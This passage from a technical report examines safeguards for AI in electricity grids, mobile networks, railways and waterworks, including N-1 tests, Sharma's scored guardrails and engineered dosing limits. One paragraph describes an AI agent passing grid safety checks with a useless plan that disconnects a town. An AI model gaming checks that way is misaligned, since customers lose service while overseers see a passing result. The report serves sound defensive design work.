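False alarms can also cancel the safety benefit. Each one replaces a good dose with a fallback dose. If the fallback is dangerous once in 500 uses, the 1,000 false alarms will cause two dangerous doses a year, slightly more than the 1.9 the check prevents. An operator using a sensitive check therefore needs a fallback that is dangerous far less often than once in 500 uses.

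A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose it examines only the doses that the first check flagged, clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real ones. About ten false alarms a year remain, but the number of dangerous doses that get through rises from 0.1 to about 0.2 a year. The operator avoids 990 needless switches to the fallback each year but lets through about one more dangerous dose every ten years. That may well be worthwhile if the fallback is unreliable, but not if it is nearly always safe.

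Upstream checks have false alarms too, but they are harder to notice because no alert sounds when a program deletes a good record. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training phase, with no measured harm to the models' other abilities. At a waterworks, however, a filter that removed 8% of the records could remove every record of a storm, and the harm might not appear until the next storm.

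## Electricity grids and mobile networks

If a waterworks has to close its outlet, the town can live on stored water for a while, but an electricity grid stores far less of what it delivers. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and if it falls too far behind, operators have to cut off some customers to keep the rest connected (*load shedding*). Shutting down a mobile network isn't safe either, because a phone without a signal can't call an ambulance. In both sectors, every rejected AI output therefore needs a fallback that keeps the service running.

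### Demand forecasts and reserves

A demand forecast uses weather and calendar data to estimate, for example, tomorrow morning's peak. Operators use this estimate to decide which power stations to run. Since nobody can check the forecast's accuracy until the day arrives, the main downstream safeguard is spare generating capacity, or *reserves*, which can cover both a forecast that was too low and a power station that fails.

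How much reserve an operator needs depends on whether those two problems tend to occur together. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of σ₁ and losses of generation a standard deviation of σ₂, the standard deviation of the total shortfall is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between them. With 3 gigawatts (GW) for forecast errors and 4 GW for lost generation, the total is 5 GW if they are unrelated and 7 GW if they always rise and fall together. An operator who holds three standard deviations in reserve would need 15 GW in one case and 21 GW in the other. Severe cold pushes ρ up, because it raises heating demand and freezes equipment at power stations.

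Grid operators should plan for more than the most likely demand, because running too few power stations costs much more than running too many. If a megawatt of shortage costs *c* times as much as a megawatt of idle capacity, the cheapest plan is to cover the level that demand has a *c*/(*c* + 1) probability of staying below. When *c* is 20, that probability is about 95%. A model that produces a single number doesn't show this level, so the operator should ask the model's supplier for a range.

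### Winter Storm Elliott

The storm that froze much of the eastern United States in December 2022 tested the forecasts and reserves. Several grid operators in the south-east cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand in total, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. They describe this as the largest controlled load shedding ever recorded in the eastern grid.

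Many grid operators aim for a forecast error of about 3% or less. PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people, had missed that target for its daily peak only once between 1 and 23 December. But early on 23 December it forecast a load of 119,745 MW for 8 am the next day, which was 8.62% too low, according to slides by Sotkiewicz. That implies a true load of about 131,000 MW, some 11,300 MW above the forecast. Most operators in the worst-hit area also underestimated their peaks on both days.

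A monthly average can hide such a day, just as the dosing model's average accuracy can hide its errors in storms, so the operator needs a separate error figure for the coldest days.

On 14 December, the National Weather Service predicted severe cold, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public power company, recognised that an arctic outbreak was likely over the Christmas weekend. Electricity demand in such weather was harder to predict.

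TVA's winter planning shows why. It used 24 regression models to predict demand, one for each hour of the day, trained on the previous three years. Their inputs included the temperature in the region's five largest cities, a weighted average of the last 72 hours' temperatures, and the month, weekday and holidays. TVA then ran the models on temperatures going back to 1960 to estimate how much demand past cold spells would place on today's grid. These estimates combined recorded temperatures with a relation between weather and demand that the models had learned from three recent winters.

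That relation may not hold in deeper cold. Suppose demand rises by 500 MW for each degree Celsius the temperature falls, but by 700 MW per degree below −8°C, when heat pumps switch to backup heaters. A model trained on little data from below −8°C will underestimate demand by 1,200 MW at −14°C, about the low in Chattanooga, Tennessee, on 23 December.

TVA's models also assumed that the most extreme weather would come in January. In PJM's area, the rapid cooling coincided with a holiday weekend and produced unprecedented demand for December, according to the American Public Power Association. A model usually learns that demand falls on holidays, when offices close. If all the holidays in its training data were mild, it may predict the same drop on a freezing Christmas Eve, when many people are at home with the heating on. The training data contained cold days and holidays, but probably too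 few cold holidays.

### Why the reserves ran short

PJM narrowly avoided cutting off customers on 23 December, when demand exceeded its forecast and power stations failed. For that afternoon, PJM had forecast demand of almost 127 GW and expected 156 GW of capacity, a margin of 29 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. Demand was about 10% above the forecast, which used up 13 GW of the margin. Between 8 am and 5 pm, power stations with a combined output of about 20 GW failed or had to reduce their output. The margin would have covered either problem alone, but together they came to 33 GW. In response, PJM cut its exports, paid customers to use less and borrowed reserves from its neighbours to the north-east.

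The losses were worse by 8 am the next day, 24 December, when about 46 GW of PJM's generation had unexpectedly failed. PJM's winter plan had allowed for 16.5 GW of generator outages, plus 6.2 GW for its largest single failure and 6.1 GW for an hour with no wind or sun.

The other reserves had the same weakness. Gas production in most of the country fell by 18% as wells and equipment froze, so gas-fired stations that were meant to back one another up ran short of the same fuel. The cold also affected neighbouring grids. On the afternoon of 23 December, PJM stopped sending 400 MW to the Kentucky company LG&E/KU because it needed the power itself. TVA then supplied 400 MW, but stopped at about 6 pm when it faced a shortage of its own. LG&E/KU began cutting off customers at 5.58 pm.

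Even customers' promises to use less proved unreliable. Companies that arrange such cuts told PJM they could reduce demand by 7,400 MW on 24 December but delivered 2,400 MW, according to Utility Dive. (The inquiry's figure of 3,500 MW adds the 1,100 MW they delivered the day before.)

Much of this came from inaccurate live inputs. PJM chose its reserves from data that power station owners had submitted, and it often learned that a station couldn't run only when it was due to start. Even with a perfect demand forecast, an operator could have relied on capacity that wasn't available. At PJM, 186 generating units failed to start, and a third of these were gas units that reported having no fuel or too little. Across the storm area, more than three-quarters of the units that had unplanned outages because of freezing did so at temperatures above the minimum in their own documents.

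Adding reserves downstream helps less than calculated if nobody checks the data about them upstream. FERC and NERC recommended that power station owners report their temperature limits in real time and consider testing their frost protection every year before winter. They also noted that a station may keep running in temperatures too cold for it to start. Operators can therefore start vulnerable stations before the cold arrives.

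PJM made 30 recommendations of its own in its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (July 2023), including a review of how it measures the performance of customers who are paid to cut demand. PJM has since said it improved its communication with generators and made them more accountable for reporting and testing. Change in the wider industry has been slower. When the inquiry reported in 2023, the NERC standards for extreme cold were not due to take full effect until May 2028.

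Demand forecasts have become very accurate in ordinary weather. PJM's error for hourly peaks was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*. But in a storm in late January 2026, PJM again had relatively large errors, this time because it forecast too much demand. Overestimating demand leaves power stations idle, which is less harmful than underestimating it, which can cause blackouts. The errors also suggest that forecasts are still weakest in extreme weather, so a low average error does not justify holding fewer reserves in a storm.

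### What the Texas grid operator uses AI for

ERCOT manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas. Its August 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, lists dozens of possible applications, but very few were in use at the time.

| Status in August 2025 | Use | What can check the output |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Forecasts of how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use | Later readings; reserves |
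| In development | A detector of abnormal market prices | Staff who trace the price to its cause |
| Proposed | Forecasts of power-station failures | Later outages; reserves |
| Proposed | Warnings of weather in which demand forecasts may be unreliable | Comparison with past errors |
| Proposed | Faster calculation of the cheapest safe dispatch | An ordinary power-flow calculation |
| Proposed | A language model that suggests actions in an emergency | A power-flow calculation and the control-room staff |

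The tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. ERCOT averages the results of several models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme conditions. The separate network is sensible because averaging models that were all trained on ordinary weather still gives a forecast for ordinary weather. But it also has few extreme days to learn from.

At ERCOT, staff found an upstream fault downstream, in market prices. Most abnormal prices came from wrong input data in the program that decides, every few minutes, how much each power station should produce. ERCOT was using fixed rules to look for these errors, and some could go undetected for over six months. The new detector examines the inputs and prices together. ERCOT says early results are promising but gives no error rates.

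Two of the proposals deserve more suspicion than the rest. A model that forecasts power-station failures would be very useful in a storm like Elliott, but it would have few such storms to learn from. A language model that recommends load shedding in an emergency would come close to making safety decisions in operational technology, which CISA warns against. ERCOT itself lists weak adaptation to physical principles and a lack of safety guardrails among the limitations of language models, and sees the models as supporting tools under expert oversight.

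Poor data is a more immediate obstacle. ERCOT describes much of the data its applications produce as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access, and says fixing this should be its top priority. An operator with such data will probably gain more from fixing it than from choosing a better model.

### Testing an action before taking it

Operators can test a proposed change to the grid before making it, though they can't test future demand in advance. The change may be to *dispatch*, which sets the output of each power station, or to *switching*, which connects or disconnects lines and other equipment. Operators use a power-flow calculation to work out how much power each line would carry after the change. They then repeat the calculation with each component removed in turn, to see whether the grid would survive its loss. Engineers call this the N-1 test because it leaves all but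 one of the grid's N components in service.

A grid with three nodes is enough to show what the test adds. Power stations at A and B supply a town at C that uses 180 MW. Three identical lines join the nodes in a triangle, except that equipment at one end limits line A–B to 100 MW, while A–C and B–C can each carry 200 MW. Power spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the easier one. Two-thirds of what A sends to the town goes straight there and one-third goes through B. If A produces *a* and B produces *b*, a simplified calculation gives these flows:

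- A–C carries (2*a* + *b*)/3
- B–C carries (*a* + 2*b*)/3
- A–B carries (*a* − *b*)/3, where a negative result means that power flows from B to A

Suppose power from A is cheaper, so an AI proposes producing all 180 MW there. The lines would carry 120, 60 and 60 MW, all well within their limits, so the plan would pass an ordinary limit check. But if line A–C failed, all 180 MW would have to go through B, putting 180 MW on a line that can carry 100 MW, so the plan fails the N-1 test.

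| Output of A and B | Load on A–B if A–C fails | Load on A–B if B–C fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 0 MW | 180 MW | 0 MW | Reject |
| 100 and 80 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW | Accept, just |
| 90 and 90 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW | Accept |

The cheapest plan that survives the loss of any line therefore takes 100 MW from A. Power stations can fail too. If A stops, B has to produce another 100 MW, so the test must also check that B has that much in reserve and can raise its output in time.

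Switching changes which failures the grid can survive. An AI might propose disconnecting A–C for maintenance under the second plan. The remaining lines could carry the load, but if B–C then failed, the whole town would lose power. The test therefore has to start from the grid as it will be after the switch, with each remaining component removed in turn.

This is a strong safeguard because the solver (the program that does the calculation) doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning. But it needs an accurate model of the grid's current state, which comes from state estimation and the reported positions of switches. If that model is wrong, the safeguard fails, as would the gate for agents. The simplified equations also ignore voltage, so engineers need the full calculation before a real action. During Elliott, PJM and TVA had to work together to resolve low voltages in part of Kentucky, which a calculation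 of power flows alone might not have predicted.

The N-1 test also assumes that components fail one at a time. Before the winter of 2022, grid companies in the south-east tested their lines against single failures. In separate studies they simulated an extra 12 GW flowing across the region and demand at least 10% above normal in one area at a time. None of the studies found the transmission lines inadequate. Then 1,702 generating units across the eastern grid failed, reduced their output or didn't start. The studies may have been right about the lines, but a grid's ability to survive any single failure is weak evidence that it can survive hundreds with the same cause.

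Testing every pair of failures isn't practical. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures but almost 50 million possible pairs. If each calculation took a hundredth of a second, the single failures would take under two minutes and the pairs nearly six days. Engineers can instead test a few groups of components that could fail from the same cause, such as all the power stations on one gas pipeline. PJM included such a case in its winter plan, but at 6.2 GW it was far smaller than the loss that occurred.

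### Using AI to speed up the test

ERCOT says it has to limit its real-time studies because the standard calculation, which finds the cheapest dispatch that can withstand the listed failures, takes so much computing. It hopes machine learning could widen those studies. ISON (2024), in a brief for electricity system operators, lists rapid testing of failures and AI advice on which lines to connect as potential research areas.

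Whether using AI for grid dispatch is safe depends on what the AI replaces. If it proposes a dispatch and an ordinary solver then tests it, a bad proposal only wastes time. If the AI predicts the test result and nobody runs the solver, the operator has replaced the downstream safeguard with another model.

The AI can pick the 500 failures it considers most dangerous out of 10,000, and the solver can test only those. This cuts the work by 95%, but any dangerous failure the AI leaves out goes untested. The operator can limit this risk by adding a random sample of the other failures to every run, and by running the full list whenever there is time and counting the dangerous failures the AI missed.

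### What happens after a rejection

When the solver rejects an action, the simplest fallback is to leave the grid as it is. This is fine if the action was only meant to save money, but it may be dangerous if the action was meant to relieve an overloaded line, since the line will keep heating up in the meantime.

Control room staff deal with this by planning their response in advance. On the evening of 23 December 2022, the grid operator MISO could have solved a problem in south-eastern Wisconsin by making large changes to the output of local power stations. Instead, it planned how staff would respond if a particular failure occurred, which allowed it to leave the grid as it was. An AI's proposal could come with a similar plan, but the solver should test the plan as well as the proposal, and someone has to confirm that staff could carry it out before the equipment overheats.

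Language-model agents can use the solver's result to try again. The agent proposes an action, a program translates it into changes to the grid model, and the solver returns a list of broken limits. The agent revises its proposal until the proposal passes or the agent runs out of attempts. To judge such a system, an operator needs to know how often it solves the problem and how often it takes a harmful action, with and without the solver.

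Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals are good, and the solver accepts all of those and rejects 95% of the bad ones. The results below assume that each new attempt is as likely to be good as the one before.

| Arrangement | Problem solved | Bad action taken | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Solver, one attempt | 70% | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| Solver, up to three attempts | 95.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

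With one attempt, the solver makes the agent much safer but doesn't help it solve more problems. Extra attempts let the agent solve most of the remaining problems, but they also give bad proposals more chances to get through. A supplier who reports only that the solver raised the success rate from 70% to 95.6% leaves out the most important figure, which is how often bad proposals get through. The table also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because an agent that misunderstood the problem the first time may well misunderstand it again.

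An agent may also pass the solver's checks with a useless plan. In the three-node grid, disconnecting the town keeps every line within its limits, even after any single failure. The checks therefore have to cover service as well, for example by requiring that the town still receives 180 MW. If load shedding is necessary, it should need separate approval from the control room, and the agent should have no permission to disconnect customers on a protected list, such as hospitals.

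### Grading checks in a mobile network

A mobile network can't test every change this way, because there are too many changes and no single calculation shows whether one is safe. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes matching the check to the danger of each action. Sharma, who works at the network equipment maker Ericsson, argues that no telecoms standard puts a check between an AI's output and the live network. The standard response to a bad output is currently to switch off the whole AI function, which also blocks its good outputs.

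In Sharma's example, an energy-saving program detects no traffic in a cell (the area one set of antennas serves) and selects it for shutdown. The decision is correct given the program's data, but this is the only cell in the area that carries emergency calls.

The proposed safeguard gives every action six scores, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Sharma gives the scores for this case but not the total, which is 13.

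| What the score measures | Range | Weight | Switching off the emergency cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the network the action affects | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 (one cell) |
| Type of action | 0 to 4 | 1 | 3 (deactivate) |
| Importance of the service | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 (emergency) |
| How independently the program acts | 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 (no human approval) |
| How hard the action is to reverse | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 (reversible after a delay) |
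| Unusual patterns in recent actions | 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 0 (normal) |
| **Total** | | | **13 out of a possible 21** |

The total determines which of four checks the action has to pass:

- **Below 5:** the network carries out the action and logs it.
- **From 5:** a program compares the action with fixed limits.
- **From 9:** one independent reviewer, which may be another model or a set of rules, has to agree.
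- **From 13:** a panel reviews the action. Normally two of three reviewers must agree, but actions that affect emergency services need all three.

The proposed shutdown of the emergency cell therefore goes to a panel for review. In Sharma's walkthrough, a simple rule-based reviewer approves the shutdown because the cell has no load. A machine-learning reviewer rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage, and a third reviewer finds that it would break the minimum coverage requirement. The system blocks the shutdown and notifies the operator. A cautious default is easy to justify here because keeping the idle cell running only uses some electricity.

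To score an action, the system looks up its type instead of trusting the program's description, so a compromised program can't disguise a shutdown as a harmless reading. The score for unusual patterns can detect a setting that swings back and forth within its limits. For example, a routine change to an ordinary broadband cell scores 7 and gets a limit check, but if the program keeps reversing the change, the total rises to 10 and a reviewer has to check it.

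### How the score can fail

The total of 13 is the minimum for a panel. If the operator lowered the weight on service importance from 1.5 to 1.4, the total would be 12.6, and a single reviewer would decide. If that reviewer were the one that looks only at load, the cell would shut down.

Wrong records could also leave only one reviewer, even if nobody changes a weight. If the network's database lists the emergency cell as ordinary broadband, its importance score falls from 6 to 3 and the total falls to 10, so a second reviewer isn't required. A reviewer that reads the same database would share the error, so the operator also needs an upstream check on the list of emergency cells.

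If nobody has defined limits for a setting, Sharma counts the limit check as passed and adds a note to the log. This keeps a new setting from stopping the network, but it means the least understood settings get the weakest check. It would be safer to send them to a reviewer until someone has defined the limits. Broad limits can also let serious errors through. Sharma's example range for transmission power is 0 to 46 dBm, or a thousandth of a watt to about 40 watts. A program could make a cell nearly useless by cutting its power by a factor of about 40,000 and still stay within the limits.

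None of the six scores measures the harm of *not* acting. Suppose the emergency cell does go off by mistake and the same program tries to turn it back on a few minutes later. Activating a cell scores 2 instead of 3, and an action that is easy to reverse scores 0. But because the program is contradicting its own recent decision, the pattern score adds 3:

1 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 14

Restoring emergency calls would score higher than cutting them off did, and all three reviewers would have to agree to it. Sharma's design uses urgency only to choose between conflicting actions. An operator who adopted the scheme should exempt a return to the last known good configuration, after testing that the exemption can't be used to restore something unsafe.

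The rules for missing reviewers also need work. If too few members of a panel respond in time, a single reviewer can decide instead, and the system blocks the action only if nobody responds. For actions that need one reviewer, one passage has the system fall back to the limit check when no suitable reviewer is available, while another requires it to escalate the action and notify the operator. The difference matters because reviewers are most likely to be unreachable when the network is already in trouble. If the reviewers needed for a shutdown are unavailable, the system should leave the cell on.

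For fast control loops that can't wait for a reviewer, Sharma's lighter version compares actions with locally stored limits and looks for unusual patterns only after the action has happened. Anything outside the limits, or missing from a list of approved actions, goes to the slower system for a full review. Sharma acknowledges that this is less safe. Safety depends heavily on the local limits, and operators should probably keep cell shutdowns out of the fast loop altogether, since shutdowns to save electricity can wait a few seconds.

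Two actions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. If two neighbouring cells both carry emergency calls, one program may switch off the first because the second is still on, while another switches off the second because the first is still on. Sharma's conflict check covers only actions on the same piece of equipment, so it would not detect this conflict. A possible remedy, based on the grid's N-1 test, is to check before any shutdown whether emergency calls would still get through if one more cell failed. The program would have to count shutdowns awaiting approval as if they had already happened.

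A fixed rule guards against the worst outcomes better than a score does. Sharma suggests that a simple reviewer could enforce a rule such as never deactivating the last cell that serves emergency calls. If the operator applied that rule to every action, whatever its total score, the rule would still hold when a weight changed or a reviewer was missing. The operator would then use the score to decide how much scrutiny to give everything else. The rule still needs a correct coverage map, so someone should check the map against test calls made on the ground.

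These criticisms concern only a design, because nobody has reported a field trial of it. Sharma says that the design offers no formal guarantee of safety, that its speed and false alarms still need measuring, and that operators must keep testing models before deploying them. The evaluation consists of matching features of the design to known attacks and to articles of the EU AI Act. The legal matching is generous in places. For instance, it counts automatic blocking as a way to override the AI's output, although the Act's article on human oversight is about what people can do.

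Sharma recommends first running the system in a mode that only logs what it would have done. During that period, an operator could plant test cases, such as a proposal to switch off an emergency cell whose database entry is wrong, and count how many ordinary energy-saving actions the system would have blocked.

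## Railways, water treatment and nuclear power

A train can usually stop, a dosing pump can switch off and a reactor can shut down, so a separate protection system can force railways, waterworks and nuclear plants into a safe state. Electricity grids and mobile networks mostly lack such a state. An operator can worry less about using AI alongside a protection system, but only for the hazards that system covers.

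### Interlocking and train dispatching

On a railway, the *interlocking* controls which signals can show "proceed". Before it clears a signal, it checks that the points (the movable rails that steer a train) are in position and locked, that no other train occupies the track ahead, and that the route doesn't conflict with one already set. If a signaller has set a route across a junction for one train, the interlocking blocks any conflicting route until that train has passed, whether the request comes from a person, a timetable program or an AI.

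Dispatching, the choice of which train goes first and on which track, is therefore a fairly safe job for an AI. A bad choice can delay thousands of passengers, but it can't put two trains on a collision course if every request goes through the interlocking and the trains obey the signals.

*DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a system that advises dispatchers at DB InfraGO, the company that runs most of Germany's rail network. ADA-PMB takes a snapshot of the trains, the timetable and any track closures, then searches for the routes, speeds and train order that give the least total delay, counting delays to higher-priority trains more heavily. The search uses ordinary mathematical optimisation, and machine learning only supplies hints. When the previous solution is no use for a particular train, a model predicts a speed profile that may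 help the solver find a good plan sooner.

The solver doesn't have to follow the hints. It has 60 seconds, and the system discards any plan that is not provably within 10% of the best possible one. Suppose a plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay. If the solver proves that no plan can have less than 92, the plan passes. If a bad hint wastes so much time that the solver can prove only that no plan has less than 85, the dispatchers get no new advice from that run. A faulty hint can therefore deprive dispatchers of advice, but it can't make the system accept a plan outside the 10% limit. Richta (2025) reports in *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* that the hints improve the solver's performance by up to about 10%.

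DB InfraGO also had a legal reason for this design, since it must not favour one train company over another. Zieger and Richta considered pure machine learning unsuitable because its choices are hard to explain or prove optimal.

The proof applies only to the railway as the data describe it. If the data don't show that a platform is closed, the plan rated best may send a train there. ADA-PMB therefore uses rules to check that its inputs are plausible, and compares each finished plan with the latest train positions before issuing advice. A dispatcher then accepts or rejects the advice. If the dispatcher accepts it, they telephone the signaller, who checks that it is safe and can also refuse it.

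Zieger and Richta report that staff do not carry out some recommendations because doing so requires a telephone call, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts, when good advice should be most valuable. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the company plans to replace the calls with digital messages by the end of 2027. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line that no dispatcher monitors, signallers already use the advice directly, which removes one human check but leaves the interlocking in place.

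### What the dispatching results show

Around Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 (70%) of ADA-PMB's recommendations about merging trains and did not follow 3,048. Richta reports that a measure of lateness improved by about 100 seconds on average when trains ran in the recommended order, though the effect varied widely from place to place. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) had already reported the same acceptance rate and 100-second gain, so the figures probably come from the system's early operation there.

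They may also overstate the benefit, because the dispatchers chose which advice to follow. If they tended to reject it when traffic was already disrupted, those trains would have lost time anyway. Withholding the advice in a random sample of conflicts would give a fairer comparison, and the interlocking would keep the trial safe.

Deutsche Bahn has a second assistant, KI Dispo, for dispatchers at its train-operating companies. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning in a simulated railway. RAILTARGET's *AI to Revolutionize Rail Operations in Germany* reports that a tool, apparently KI Dispo, avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on the suburban networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich, or about 160 minutes a day. Munich's central section alone carries around 900 trains a day, so the average reduction in delay per train was only seconds, although most of the reduction may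 have come on a few badly disrupted days.

In Stuttgart, the tool simulates several options at about 100 times real speed, according to Global Railway Review. Dispatchers can fast-forward through the traffic and see how a decision would affect punctuality. This is a useful downstream check because an interlocking doesn't predict how a decision will affect later traffic.

Trains on a single-track line can pass each other only where there is a loop with a second track. If an AI sends two eastbound trains into the loop, one on each track, while a westbound train approaches on the single line, the interlocking may accept every route because none conflicts with another at the time. The three trains are then safe but deadlocked, because the eastbound trains can't leave until the westbound train moves, and it can't enter the loop while they occupy both tracks. *Spurplan-4*, a project at the German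 Aerospace Center (DLR), investigates deadlocks that occur in simulations after AI dispatching decisions, and uses records of real journeys to check the simulator.

Dividing the network can cause a milder version of the problem. ADA-PMB can't solve the whole network in a minute, so separate copies handle separate areas. In an example from Zieger and Richta, one copy schedules a fast train to overtake a slow one. Without this update, the neighbouring copy plans for the old order and makes an oncoming train wait much longer than necessary. Passing each copy's results to its neighbours helps, but the plans may take several runs to match.

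Interlocking also depends on information from people and equipment. It may have no data showing that a train is too tall for a tunnel, or that a crew is working on a track nobody has blocked. The records of closures and train types therefore need checking upstream, even though a protection system stands between the AI and the signals.

### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

An interlocking detects trains, but it usually doesn't detect a fallen tree or a person on the track. On an ordinary line, the driver watches for these obstacles. A driverless train needs AI to do this, and if the AI misses an obstacle, the train carries on and there is no command for a downstream check to refuse. As with the pollution detector at the waterworks, most of the assurance has to come from the sensors, the training data and the tests.

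The publicly funded German project safe.trAIn examined how to show that such a detector is safe enough for a regional train. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) gives a target of missing at most about 1% of obstacles, which the project derived from the requirement that the system be as good overall as a human driver.

Showing that a detector meets the target would take about 300 independent test scenarios without a miss, or about 470 with one miss. A minute of video can contain over a thousand images of the same person on the same track, but it counts as one scenario. Engineers who want the same evidence for conditions such as fog, darkness and snow need about 300 scenarios for each.

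Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so nobody can collect that many by waiting. The project used simulated scenes as well as real data, which raises the question of whether a detector that finds a simulated person will find a real one. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 AI-specific concerns that a safety case has to address. They found suitable methods for many of them, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and badly chosen test sets. For four concerns, the project could not show that it had reduced the risk enough:

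- **Simulated data.** Researchers can measure the gap between simulated and real images, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that shows the gap to be harmless.
- **Corner cases.** Engineers need a way to find the rare situations in which the detector may fail, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike its training data.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to keep the model's various kinds of uncertainty under control in service.
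- **Drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed, but the project had not applied them to its train.

The first two are the most serious, because a train operator can't avoid them by collecting a little more data. The 1% target depends on simulated scenarios, and the project could not establish their value.

Some of its other checks can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy score. In one test, engineers measured how much the model relied on the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails" when it recognised an obstacle. The two scores were identical, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the model was relying on the context the two share. A model that has learned the surroundings instead of the object could score well in testing and then miss a person in an unusual place. The remedy was to retrain the model with images that contained the missing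 concept.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* presents PROWL, which detects unfamiliar objects, and a German standard for describing the conditions in which a railway AI may operate. In Zeller's examples, PROWL detected a shopping trolley that was not on the list of expected objects. These methods are useful, but according to DIN, the German standards body, the partners validated the train only as a concept in a virtual test field.

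Different sensors can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. The project's design combines laser scanners with a camera, and AI detectors with one that doesn't use AI. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) relies on the same principle for driverless freight trains. If two channels each miss 10% of obstacles independently, and the train brakes when either detects one, together they miss only 1%. But if 2% of obstacles appear in fog too thick for either channel to detect them, the pair misses about 3%. Braking when either channel reports an obstacle causes more false alarms, but these are easier to accept on a railway than in most places because a stopped train is usually safe.

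A speed limit shortens a train's stopping distance, so its AI doesn't have to detect people from as far away. The AutomatedTrain project is limited to journeys to and from the depot without passengers, at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 90 metres to stop from 40 km/h, compared with about 1,400 metres from 160 km/h. The project's trains also run under a signalling system that keeps them apart, so the AI doesn't need to look for other trains.

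Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that Siemens and Deutsche Bahn have demonstrated GoA4 journeys on an open rail network. GoA4 is the highest grade of train automation, with no staff on board. The train scanned for obstacles throughout the journey, according to Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project*. A demonstration shows that the system can work, but measuring how often it fails would take far more encounters with obstacles.

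### Engineered controls in water treatment

At K-water's Hwaseong plant, AI sets dosing rates with minimal human involvement, so a safeguard against a wrong dose can't depend on someone noticing it. One option is an *engineered control*, a physical or mechanical limit that works without software. The idea comes from Cyber-Informed Engineering, a method that the US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed for designing equipment that stays safe even when an attacker controls the computers.

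Bochman, who helped develop the method at Idaho and now works for a water consultancy, applies it to waterworks in *AI Guardrails #3*. Before an AI can influence a physical process, engineers should work out the worst thing it could recommend and install hard limits that keep the result survivable. A pressure relief valve, for instance, opens at its set pressure whatever pressure the control system registers. For chemical dosing, Bochman calls for a maximum feed rate that no algorithm can exceed.

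At the hypothetical waterworks, the highest permitted chlorine dose is 4 milligrams per litre. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, reaching that dose takes 40 litres of chlorine solution an hour, so engineers could install a pump that can't deliver more. Neither a wrong dose setting nor a hacked controller could then make the pump exceed that rate.

Because the limit is fixed, it allows a higher dose when the flow falls. If the flow drops to 250 cubic metres an hour at night, 40 litres an hour gives 16 milligrams per litre. Engineers could instead install four pumps of 10 litres an hour, and a mechanical switch in the main that cuts the power to three of them when the flow is low. The highest possible dose at night would then be 4 milligrams per litre, the same as at full flow. A stronger solution could still exceed this dose. At 150 grams per litre instead of 100, the four pumps could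 give 6 milligrams per litre at full flow, so staff need to test each delivery before it goes into the tank.

Too little chlorine is harder to prevent physically. One of the four pumps could run constantly, outside the AI's control, which would guarantee at least 1 milligram per litre at full flow. But the same pump would give 4 milligrams per litre at night, when the water might need only 2. The pumps also couldn't correct the dose if the AI set it at 1.2 milligrams on a day when the water needed 2. Preventing or catching that error requires good training data, checks on the live readings and an independent chlorine sensor that can close the plant's outlet.

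Bochman also wants utilities to practise working without their systems for increasingly long periods, starting with a day without the supervisory control system, then a week without power and a month without AI. Many waterworks can still run by hand, but he thinks electricity companies have largely lost that ability. Practice runs would also give staff a record of how the plant performs without the AI. Without that record, they may not notice if the AI's advice has been getting slightly worse for months.

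His demand for a qualified person in the loop for every AI action that could affect public health is less practical, because routine chlorine doses are too frequent to approve one by one. The demand makes more sense for generative AI, his main subject, than for a dosing model that physical limits already constrain. He bases his case for engineered controls on physics and engineering principles, and reports no plant results showing that they work with AI.

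### Idaho's workbook for choosing safeguards

Idaho's own guide to choosing safeguards is Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*. They wrote it for electricity companies, but most of its questions would suit a waterworks. It has five steps:

1. Identify the problem that the organisation wants to solve.
2. Choose a use of AI, and rate how serious its failure could be and how mature the technology is.
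3. Check whether the organisation is ready, including its data, staff, budget and management of risk.
4. Describe the planned system in detail, and decide whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose the safeguards.

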